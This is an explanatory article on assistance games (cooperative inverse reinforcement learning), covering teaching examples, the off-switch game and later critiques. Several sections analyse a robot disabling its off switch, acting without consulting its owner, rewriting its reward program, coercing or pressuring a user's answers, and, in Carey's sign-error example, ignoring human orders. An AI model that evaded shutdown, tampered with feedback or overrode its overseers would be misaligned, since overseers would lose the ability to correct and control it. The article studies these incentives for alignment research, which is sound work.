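# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and the assumption of fixed human preferences

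## What is an assistance game?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine who work on the same task when only the person knows what would count as success. Both receive the same score, but the machine starts out uncertain about what earns a good score and has to learn this from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and researchers at first called it CIRL, after the paper's title. "Assistance game" is now the usual name and, strictly, a broader term. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, explained on the podcast AXRP that he and his co-authors meant CIRL as the simplest base case of a larger family. The literature calls the machine "the robot" whether or not it has a body.

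The worry behind the model is that an agent whose reward comes from human signals, such as clicks or approval ratings, gains by controlling those signals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, another of the four authors, argues that social media algorithms that select content to maximise clicks will learn to make users more predictable in what they click on. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) see the same problem in chatbots in *AssistanceZero*, since annotators who have been fooled by a bad answer still rate it highly, and training on their ratings favours deception. In an assistance game, the reward instead depends on a hidden fact about the person, and the person's behaviour is only evidence about that fact.

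### The models it builds on

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard description of choices made over time. For example, a commuter is at a certain place and time (the state), can walk or wait for the bus (the actions), and ends up somewhere else with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action (the transitions). A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, such as minus one for every minute of delay. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less.

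In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision-maker cannot see the whole state. A doctor, for example, sees a fever and a test result but not the infection itself, so she assigns probabilities to the possible illnesses, called her belief state, and revises them with each new result. POMDPs are much harder to solve than MDPs because a plan has to include a response to everything the decision-maker might observe.

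Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) runs planning backwards. Planning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour; IRL starts from behaviour and infers the reward function behind it, as someone might conclude from a colleague's trips to the coffee machine that he likes coffee. Since people slip, many versions of IRL assume a noisily rational (or Boltzmann-rational) human, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when less is at stake:

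$$\pi^H(a \mid s,\theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for what the person wants, and $Q$ for the total reward she can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks the best action. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large she almost always picks the best one.

A robot that used IRL alone and adopted the inferred reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot that watches its owner's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee, when it should brew a cup while its owner washes. Having the robot maximise the person's reward easily fixes this. A deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts without considering the observer. Someone who knows that a new robot is watching will do things that don't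 help make the coffee, such as showing it where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted a model in which such teaching is rational.

### The definition

Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

where the superscripts H and R mark the human and the robot. A kitchen game from Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes the items concrete. A person wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and cannot tell the robot which.

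| Item | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | World states, visible to both players | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | Actions open to the human and to the robot | Prepare one unit of an ingredient, or do nothing |
| $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ | Probability of the next world state, given the present one and both actions | The amounts go up by what the players prepared |
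| $\Theta$ | Possible values of the reward parameter $\theta$, which only the human observes | Sandwich or soup |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | The reward function that both players share | 1 for the dish the person wants, otherwise 0 |
| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | Prior over the starting state and $\theta$, known to both players | An empty counter, with even odds on the two dishes |
| $\gamma$ | Discount factor between 0 and 1 | How much less a later meal counts |

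Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and $\theta$ from $P_0$. Only the human observes $\theta$. At every step, both players see the current world state, each picks an action, both receive the reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, and each observes what the other did. The transition function then produces the next state. In some later papers, the human moves first so that the robot can respond within the same step.

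One detail of the set-up is easy to miss. The robot's policy is a function of past states and past actions, and the rewards do not appear among its inputs. The robot "receives" reward only in the sense that the modeller scores its policy by it. If it could read the numbers off as they arrived, it would have a direct line to $\theta$ and much less need to watch the human. The pair of policies is optimal when it maximises the expected discounted sum

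$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

with the average taken over the prior as well as over chance events in the world. Nothing in this expression mentions learning or teaching. Both arise because they raise the shared total: the human does better with a well-informed partner, and the robot does better when it knows what to aim for. The same uncertainty about $\theta$ drives the off-switch game, a related model of when a robot will let a person turn it off.

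Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\theta$ as static. The transition function maps a world state and the two players' actions to a new world state, and does not involve $\theta$. Malik and colleagues make this explicit in their equations with a factor that equals one when the next $\theta$ is the same as the present one and zero otherwise. So neither player can change what the human wants. The robot's actions can change the world, and through it what the human does next, but the reward still depends on the $\theta$ drawn at the start of the game.

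How reasonable it is to treat $\theta$ as fixed depends on what $\theta$ stands for. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said it could represent something like a person's overall welfare, in the moral philosopher's sense. A fixed $\theta$ is then plausible, but it is doubtful that the person observes it at the start, and the link from $\theta$ to her behaviour may be very complicated. If $\theta$ is closer to how someone feels from day to day, the usual assumptions about behaviour fit better, but the assumption that $\theta$ never changes is, in his words, "just wrong".

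### Why the robot's beliefs are all it needs to remember

When two players act separately on different information, the problem is, in general, a decentralised POMDP. The known general methods for solving it take doubly exponential time, because each player has to reason about what the other has seen and believes. A CIRL game is much simpler because both players see the world state and each other's actions, and the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns once.

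This allows the game to be recast as a problem for one imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players see. At each step the coordinator issues an action for the robot and a decision rule for the human, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human applies the rule to her private $\theta$, and the coordinator learns something about $\theta$ from her action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the coordinator's task is a single-agent POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states, and that every pair of policies in the game has a corresponding coordinator policy with the same expected reward.

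A classic theorem about POMDPs then does the rest: an optimal policy needs nothing from the past except the current belief state. In a CIRL game the world state is in plain view, so the belief concerns $\theta$ alone, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current world state and the robot's posterior (plus, for the human, $\theta$ itself). Earlier moves matter only for the mark they left on the world and for what they revealed about $\theta$. After each human action the robot revises its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

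$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H \mid s, b, \theta)$$

In the kitchen example, the robot initially considers the two dishes equally likely and assumes that the person ignores it and picks at random among the ingredients her dish requires. She then prepares bread first with probability one half if she wants a sandwich and one third if she wants soup. When the robot sees bread, it raises the probability of a sandwich from 0.5 to 0.6. If it had seen tomatoes, it would have been certain that she wanted soup. The term $\pi^H$ is the robot's human model, its assumption about how a person with a given $\theta$ acts. With a different human model, the robot would draw a different conclusion from the same action.

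The reduction computes the best that two players could do if they agreed on everything before the human learned $\theta$. People do not take their policies from a solver, as the 2016 paper concedes. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral thesis, also shows that two policies can be best responses to each other and still fall short of the best pair. Worse, one game can have several optimal pairs in which the robot interprets the same human behaviour in opposite ways, so a person following one pair and a robot following another could do very badly.

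### Paperclips and staples

The smallest example in the 2016 paper shows why a person might accept less reward now to teach a robot. A human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at the start. The human moves once and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot watches, then moves once and can make 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

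The robot will get no further evidence about $\theta$, so it should act as if $\theta$ equalled the mean of its posterior. For example, suppose the robot knows that the human makes two staples whenever $\theta$ is below one third. If it sees two staples, its posterior will be uniform between 0 and one third, and it will act as if $\theta$ were one sixth.

If the human maximises only her own immediate reward, as standard IRL assumes of a demonstrator, she makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above 0.5, and one of each when it is exactly 0.5. The robot's best response is then to make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each, respectively. But a human who foresees this response is choosing between totals of 92 staples, 51 of each, and 92 paperclips.

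At $\theta = 0.49$, a staple is worth 0.51. Making two staples earns her 1.02 immediately, while making one of each item earns 1.00, so a demonstrator who ignores her effect on the robot makes two staples. The robot then makes 90 more, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51. Making one of each gives the highest total when 51 exceeds both $92(1-\theta)$ and $92\theta$, which holds for $\theta$ between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 and 0.554. The robot's responses remain optimal when she follows this policy, so the two policies form an equilibrium.

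The example proves that expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach a learner who expects an expert. The effect here is small. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the expected total rises from 69 to about 69.3, because for most values the robot can already learn what it needs from the human's selfish choice.

### The navigation experiment

In a larger test the gap was much wider. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a grid where each square's reward was a weighted sum of features, each measuring closeness to a landmark. They drew the list of weights, $\theta$, at random between −1 and 1. During the first half of each game, a simulated human steered a path from the middle of the map while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself, using a standard algorithm, maximum-entropy IRL, to infer the weights from the human's path.

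The experimenters compared two simulated teachers. An "expert" maximised reward along its own path, which in the paper's illustration meant heading straight for the best square and staying there. An "instructive" teacher chose its path $\tau$ by the rule

$$\tau^H = \arg\max_\tau \; \phi(\tau)^\top\theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ adds up the features met along the path and $\phi_\theta$ is the total that the robot would expect to see from someone with weights $\theta$. The rule trades reward on the path against how well the path conveys the weights, with $\eta$ setting the exchange rate. In the illustration, this teacher visited both of the high-value areas, and the robot's inferred map came out much closer to the true one.

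Both teachers faced the same 500 random settings of $\theta$, with either three or ten features. The main measure was regret, the value the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights instead of the true ones. According to the averages in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, regret with three features was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after instructive ones. With ten features, it was 16.1 and 4.3. The differences were statistically significant on all three of the paper's measures (every F above 962, p < .0001). Instructive demonstrations reduced the distance between the inferred and the true reward from 9.7 to 1.0 with three features, but only from 15.3 to 13.3 with ten, so in the harder task the robot seems to have learned enough to act well without recovering the weights closely.

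The experiment had no human participants, and the instructive teacher was designed around the algorithm the robot was running. The results therefore show what good teaching could achieve, but not whether people teach this way. A follow-up experiment varied how close to optimal the robot expected its teacher to be, and regret was lowest in the middle of the range. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a path. If it expects perfect behaviour, many different values of $\theta$ could explain the same path, so the teacher can't show the robot which one is correct.

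### Solving larger games

The coordinator trick made CIRL games solvable in principle, but the coordinator has to consider every possible decision rule for the human, and there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ of them. In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player has three possible actions, counting doing nothing. With two recipes, there are 9 rules for the human and 27 joint choices per step. With six recipes, there are 729 rules and 2,187 joint choices.

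Malik and colleagues removed this factor in 2018 by modifying the Bellman update, the step in which planning algorithms calculate the value of acting now from the value of what comes later. The human in a CIRL game knows everything, including $\theta$, so once the algorithm has a candidate plan for the robot, it can calculate what the human would do for each $\theta$ and discard her other decision rules. The algorithm then searches over only the robot's actions, and they proved that it still finds an optimal policy. With three recipes, the older exact method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds, which is about 3,500 times faster. With four or more, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one took less than half a second for up to six.

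The same change removed the need to assume that the human is perfectly rational. The algorithm needs only a rule, such as noisy rationality, that turns the value of each action into the probability that the human chooses it.

The larger games also produced stranger teaching than the office-supplies example. In the optimal solution to one kitchen game, a person who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn. Waiting wastes a move, but taking bread or meat could have meant either dish. A robot that expects to be taught can infer from the waiting that she wants a sandwich, because she would have taken tomatoes if she wanted soup. The two players made the right dish every time, whereas a pair following plain IRL failed in up to half of the games.

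These kitchen problems are still very small. Laidlaw and colleagues have since used deep reinforcement learning to train an assistant for a building game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than twenty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for players who learn over repeated rounds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) say in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that exact planning over the robot's beliefs is still too slow to do during an interaction, and they look for games that do not require it.

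In their example, a person and a robot stack blocks into one of two shapes, and the best next moves for the true shape are also good moves for the other. Suppose the robot interprets the person's moves as if she were working alone, and gives the true shape a prior probability of $b$. Her most informative move can then raise that probability to at most $2b/(1+b)$. If $b$ is below one third, the result stays under one half, and nothing she does on that turn will stop the robot from completing the wrong shape. If the robot instead expects her to choose moves for their effect on its beliefs, it becomes certain of the right shape after one move. The computation is about as fast as planning with the goal already known, but the proof covers only games in which every goal has its own signalling move that doesn't reduce the person's reward, and it assumes that the players are rational in the limit.

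## Why does the robot seem to have no reason to manipulate the human?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot tries to maximise a reward signal. If a person sends that signal by pressing buttons, the robot gets the most reward by making her press the highest-reward button all day, which researchers call wireheading. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, blames the standard formulation of reinforcement learning. He argues that the environment can supply only information about reward, so a person who rates the robot's work is giving evidence, possibly noisy, about what she wants. A robot that tampers with this evidence can only make itself worse off. And if its task is to maximise the person's original reward function, it gains nothing by changing her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

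Russell (2017) made the point about evidence in his talk slides, *Provably Beneficial AI*: "Hijacking the mechanism loses information." More recently, Laidlaw and colleagues have argued similarly that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true hidden reward, whatever feedback the human gives.

### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

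1. The robot's score depends on $\theta$. What the human says about $\theta$, or how pleased she looks, does not enter the score.
2. The draw of $\theta$ comes before the robot's first action, and nothing the robot does can alter it.
3. Apart from their direct effects on the world, the human's words and actions matter to the robot only as evidence about $\theta$.
4. A robot that reasons by Bayes' rule cannot expect to shift its own beliefs in a direction of its choosing. Whatever it plans to do, its posterior will on average equal its prior.
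5. Tampering with the evidence therefore cannot make a convenient $\theta$ more probable, even in the robot's own estimation. It can only leave the robot less well informed, and its later choices worse.

Most of this restates the definition of the game. The claim about beliefs is a small theorem of probability, often called conservation of expected evidence. Let $a$ be the robot's action and $e$ the answer or behaviour it then observes. Averaging the posterior over everything the robot might observe gives

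$$\sum_e P(e \mid a)\,P(\theta \mid e, a) = \sum_e P(\theta, e \mid a) = P(\theta \mid a) = P(\theta)$$

The first two equalities hold for any probabilities. The last one holds because, under the assumption of fixed preferences, the robot's action has no effect on $\theta$.

A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of an infection is in the same position. She may hope for a negative test, but she can't order a test that she expects to lower her estimate on average, because the possible drop from a negative result is balanced by the possible rise from a positive one. Bribing the laboratory wouldn't help either, because if she knows the report will read "negative" regardless of the patient's blood, reading it leaves her estimate at 30%.

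In the bribed laboratory example, the doctor stays at 30% only because she remembers the bribe. The robot likewise has to interpret each answer in light of what it did to obtain it, so its posterior, $P(\theta \mid e, a)$, depends on $a$ as well as on $e$.

### Forcing an answer

Suppose a robot has to deliver either package A or package B to a person who is equally likely to want one or the other. Delivering A is worth 10 if she wants A, delivering B is worth 4 if she wants B, and delivering the wrong package is worth nothing. The robot can ask her first.

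If she answers honestly, the robot always delivers the right package, and its expected reward is $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$. If it forces her to answer "A", it learns nothing from the answer. Its best choice is then to deliver A, for an expected reward of $0.5 \times 10 = 5$, which is 2 less than with an honest answer.

Suppose another robot's score counts a delivery as correct whenever it matches the person's answer. This robot also gets 7 from an honest answer, but it gets 10 every time if it forces the answer "A" and delivers A. Both robots can do the same things to the person, and they differ only in whether they are scored on what she wants or on what she says.

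Suppose that under milder pressure, someone who wants A always says so, while someone who wants B gives in and says "A" with probability $q$. The robot in the assistance game expects a reward of $7 - 2q$, and the robot scored by answers expects $7 + 3q$, so more pressure lowers the first robot's expected reward and raises the second's.

| Pressure on the person | Chance that she says "A" | Robot's belief in A after hearing "A" | Expected score by $\theta$ | Expected score by the answer |
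|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($q=0$) | 0.5 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Some ($q=0.5$) | 0.75 | 2/3 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Complete ($q=1$) | 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 10 |

In each row, the chance of hearing "A" multiplied by the robot's belief in A after hearing it is one half. Hearing "B" always rules A out, so it adds nothing to the average. Pressure makes the human give the convenient answer more often, but that answer becomes less convincing in exact proportion.

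In general, the corrupted answer can't be worth more than the honest one, because a robot with the honest answer could always corrupt it by itself. On hearing "B", it could toss a coin and, on heads, act as if it had heard "A". It would then do exactly as well as a robot that had applied the middling pressure. Since it also has better options, the honest answer is worth at least as much. The statistician David Blackwell developed this way of comparing sources of information in the 1950s.

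Changing what the person wants fails for a different reason. The game scores the delivery by the $\theta$ drawn at the start. If the robot turned someone who wants B into someone who wants A and then delivered A, she would be satisfied, but the robot would still receive nothing, no more than it did by forcing her answer. A robot scored by what she wants at the end would convert her and receive 10. The model removes this incentive by stipulating that her initial preferences count, without assuming anything about the psychology of persuasion or the robot's intentions.

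### A version in causal diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019), published a few years after CIRL, comes closest to a formal no-manipulation result. It represents decision problems as diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something for its own sake only if a chain of arrows leads from the agent's action, through that thing, to the reward. Such a chain makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one.

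The running example is a grid where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks, but the program that computes the agent's reward initially gives more reward for rocks. The agent can visit the user to have the program corrected, or step on two special squares to rewrite it directly. An ordinary optimal agent rewrites the program so that rocks and diamonds both earn reward, then collects both. The diagram shows the chain that permits this, from action to reward program to reward.

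In the diagram for CIRL and similar designs, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the reward depends on the state of the world and the user's true preferences, and no arrow leads from the agent to those preferences. The arrows from what the user says or does lead only to the agent's later decisions. In the grid, if such an agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes straight to her and then collects diamonds. It would disregard an unreliable informant added to the grid.

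They conclude from the diagram that the agent can have only one instrumental goal concerning the user's data, which is to make the data more informative about her preferences. This conclusion assumes that the data has no direct effect on the state of the world, that the reward does not depend on the data, and that the data carries no information about how the world works. The underlying property is what *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) calls uninfluenceable learning, meaning learning that is defined entirely by background facts about the environment.

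A typical CIRL game violates the assumption that the data don't affect the world. When the person in the kitchen prepares bread, the robot learns something about the dish she wants, and there is also more bread on the counter. The robot may therefore have a reason to influence her choice for the sake of the bread. That is often harmless, since the two share a reward function and good teamwork involves a lot of mutual influence. But the conclusion about informative data doesn't automatically apply to every game that fits the 2016 definition.

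An incentive to make data more informative can also lead a robot to coerce the human. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about her preferences. In the delivery example, if the person would normally shrug and say nothing, the robot gains 2 by getting a truthful answer, and the argument doesn't rule out using force to get it.

The designer also has to supply a model of how the user's behaviour relates to her preferences, because the robot never observes its reward and so can't learn this from experience. The usual choice is noisy rationality, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this does not describe data the agent has tampered with. A robot with only this model might force the user to answer "A" and then treat the answer as sincere. *cirl wireheading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an early counterexample that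 relies on a similar error, in which the agent observes the human's action incorrectly. Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah have discussed whether an assistance game still protects the human when the robot can steer her answers.

### The off-switch game

If a robot has no reason to corrupt what the human says, it may also have a reason to let her stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, examined this in the smallest game they could devise. The robot has one action in mind, and its value to the human, $U$, is known to her but not to the robot. The robot has three moves:

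- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which is worth $U$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which is worth $U$, or presses the off switch, which is worth 0.

The robot gets to decide whether a person can turn it off, which may seem odd. Hadfield-Menell explained on AXRP that he and his co-authors wanted to measure the incentive to accept oversight, so the robot needed an option without oversight.

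A rational human allows the action when $U$ is at least zero and presses the switch otherwise. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to $U = +10$ and probability 0.4 to $U = -20$.

| Robot's move | If $U=+10$ | If $U=-20$ | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce and wait | 10 (she allows it) | 0 (she presses the switch) | 6 |

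Waiting is best, because the robot keeps the good case and the human removes the bad one. The paper measures the robot's incentive to wait by comparing it with the better of the two alternatives:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead. In the example, $\Delta = 6 - 0 = 6$.

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a rational human. In that case

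$$\Delta = \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\big\} \ge 0$$

so waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The two terms in the example are 6 and 8. Waiting beats switching off by 6, the expected benefit of the good case, and it beats acting by 8, the expected harm of the bad case. The smaller number is the margin over the best alternative.

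The result depends on the link between the human's decision and $U$. If lightning hit the switch half the time, waiting would be worth half of −2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. If the action had a positive expected value, waiting would halve it, and the robot would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their robot with an earlier proposal by Nate Soares and colleagues, who kept the robot's utility function and tried to add to it. At best, this produced a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. A robot that takes the human's decision as information has a positive reason to leave the switch alone, because the decision helps it choose whether to act.

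Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning "exactly analogous" to a classic theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. If $f$ ranges over the available actions and $e$ over the things an agent might learn before choosing, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_f \mathbb{E}[f \mid e] \;\ge\; \max_f \mathbb{E}[f]$$

The left side is the value of learning before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. The left side cannot be lower, because the agent could always ignore what it learns and make the same choice. In the off-switch game, the robot learns from the human's decision whether $U$ is positive or negative, which is all it needs to know.

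The theorem holds no matter how confident the robot is, but the advantage of asking may become very small. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, so that Rob is 90% sure she will like it, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. A delay that lowered the value of asking by more than 0.5 would then be enough to make Rob book without asking.

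When the robot is certain of $U$, its incentive to defer to the human is zero at best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that deferring is then optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. Over a long interaction the robot's uncertainty tends to shrink, and its reason to defer shrinks too. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell accepted this consequence, saying that if the robot has really resolved its uncertainty and someone set up the inference correctly, there is arguably no need for an off switch. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the inference was set up correctly.

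### What the theorems prove

In the original CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove results about how to solve the game and how to teach the robot, but none about manipulation. The argument that the robot has no reason to manipulate the human is based on the structure of the game, and it applies only when the conditions in the numbered steps are met.

The off-switch theorem is valid, but it covers only one decision, taken once, with a human who knows the value of the action and always chooses accordingly. If she makes mistakes, the robot has less incentive to defer to her and may even have an incentive not to. The robot also can't influence her choice. It can act without consulting her or wait for her decision, but it can't frighten her, flatter her or describe the action misleadingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list deception and physical coercion among the complications of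 the real situations their game represents, but the robot can do neither in the game. The theorem therefore shows that a robot would rather consult a reliable human than ignore her, but not what it would do if it could influence her.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game and requires, among other things, that the agent neither block the shutdown mechanism nor force its activation. A robot that talked its owner into pressing the switch would fail this requirement, but the original off-switch game has no move for that kind of persuasion.

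The game also makes the human the only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide. In the example with +10 and −20, suppose the robot could read the answer in the person's diary. Disabling the switch, reading the diary and acting only on good news would be worth 6, the same as deferring. The robot would then have no positive reason to keep the switch, and if it thought the diary even slightly more reliable than the person's decision, it would prefer the diary. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the availability of other information as a third condition for deference, alongside a robot with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose interventions are informative.

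### Can it be rational to refuse free information?

Neth accepts the theorem but objects to what it assumes about the robot. Good's result applies to an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that is unsure how it will revise its beliefs can have good reason to turn down free information.

In the delivery example, suppose the robot thinks there is a probability $\delta$ that it will scramble the person's answer, taking "A" for "B" and "B" for "A". Asking is then worth $7(1-\delta)$, because a scrambled answer always leads to the wrong package. Delivering A without asking is worth 5, so the robot does better not to ask if $\delta$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. This threshold is much lower if the robot is already confident about what the person wants. When it is 99% sure that the person wants A, delivering A at once is worth 9.9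 and a perfectly understood answer is worth 9.94, so even a 0.5% chance of scrambling makes not asking the better choice.

Neth gives two reasons to expect such doubts. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system will at best approximate it. Any physical system can also malfunction, and a sufficiently advanced one would presumably know this about itself. Any such doubt, however small, makes refusal the better choice in some situation.

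This objection to the robot's conduct is fairly mild when judged by the robot's own beliefs. A doubt of size $\delta$ can outweigh only information that the robot values at less than $\delta$ times the gap between the best and worst outcomes, so a robot with small doubts turns down only information it expects to be worth little. But that expectation comes from its prior. If the robot is 99% sure of A and the true odds are closer to even, the answer it declined to hear was worth about 2, or fifty times what it thought.

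Expected utility maximization is also not the only decision rule. Some theories give extra weight to the worst outcome, and an agent that follows one may avoid evidence because it might be misleading. Others let an agent work without precise probabilities, which can lead to the same aversion. A referee suggested not building such agents. Neth grants that this is reasonable but sees a real drawback, since many people are sensitive to risk and may want their assistants to be too.

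His other objection leaves Good's theorem intact. Rob may value learning and still be unsure that Alice's answer reflects what she wants, because she might be lying, deceiving herself or speaking over a bad line. Let the answer be wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. When Rob is 90% sure that she will like the hotel, the value of deferring is

$$0.9(1-\varepsilon)\times 45 \;+\; 0.1\,\varepsilon\times(-5) \;=\; 40.5 - 41\varepsilon$$

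where 45 is the average value of the hotel if she likes it and −5 the average if she does not. Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 1.2%.

This is consistent with the theorem about free information, because deferring is different from learning. A robot that learns hears the answer and then chooses freely, whereas a robot that defers does what the answer says and gives up the option of hearing "no" and booking anyway. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while learning is worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever Alice replied. The theorem therefore gives the robot a reason to listen to the human, but it has a reason to obey her only if her answer is reliable. The same distinction applies to the case against manipulation, since a robot may leave the evidence uncorrupted and then overrule it.

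A referee replied that a robot with good grounds to doubt the answer should not always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would agree, since they write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. Neth accepts that Rob is behaving rationally, and that his behavior may look fine to an observer if his prior is reasonable. But he objects that the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly. Once answers can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its prior over those preferences, and a good prior is presumably just as hard to write down.

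Another referee asked whether failures to defer would be common enough to matter. Neth answers that a single failure could be irreversible. In a case he borrows from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident enough in the plan and doubtful enough about the human's answer, it goes ahead without asking. Neth also sees no reason to expect such failures to be rare, because people misreport their preferences all the time. How rare they would be in a real system depends on how the robot's confidence compares with the human's error rate, and neither Neth's examples nor the original theorem can settle that.

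## What happens when the robot's prior or reward model is wrong?

Neth's objections depend on the prior, since a robot with poor starting beliefs may see little reason to consult anyone. Evidence can correct some poor priors. A robot that gives the truth a probability of 1% needs more evidence than one that gives it 50%, but it eventually learns the truth unless it has to act first, as in the block-stacking game of Lazarski and Fernández Fisac. However, a $\theta$ that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person does, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior.

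If the robot's prior leaves out its owner's true preferences, the robot may not detect the omission. Suppose it considers only two possibilities: its owner prefers tea and picks it nine mornings out of ten, or she prefers coffee and picks tea one morning in ten. In fact she likes both, and over 100 mornings she picks tea 60 times. Each tea multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers tea" by nine and each coffee divides them by nine, so a robot that starts with even odds ends up with odds of $9^{20}$ to 1, or about $10^{19}$ to 1, for a false hypothesis. Both hypotheses are wrong, but "prefers tea" fits her choices better, so the robot will grow more confident in it if she keeps choosing this way.

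The off-switch theorem and the case against manipulation both rely on averages over the robot's own probabilities. If those probabilities are wrong, the robot's actions may not have the results it expects.

### A sign error that no order can correct

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a series of small games to show how an error in the robot's prior or reward model can stop an off switch from working. At each step the human orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. There is a risky action and a safe one, and $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot has the true reward function in 90% of cases. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus instead of a minus.

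| | $\theta=0$ | $\theta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward ($2-52\theta$) | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, reward with the sign error ($2+52\theta$) | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

A robot with the correct reward function has reason to listen to the human, because it can learn from the order which column it is in. Under the faulty function, the risky action scores higher in both columns, so the robot can have the right prior over $\theta$, learn $\theta$ perfectly from the human, and still take the risky action every time. It does not account for the possibility that its function is wrong.

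The faulty robot meets $\theta=1$ in 5% of cases and loses 50 each time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so no policy for the human has a positive expected value. The highest she can get is $0.9\times1.5+0.05\times2-2.5=-1.05$, so she would do better not to use the robot.

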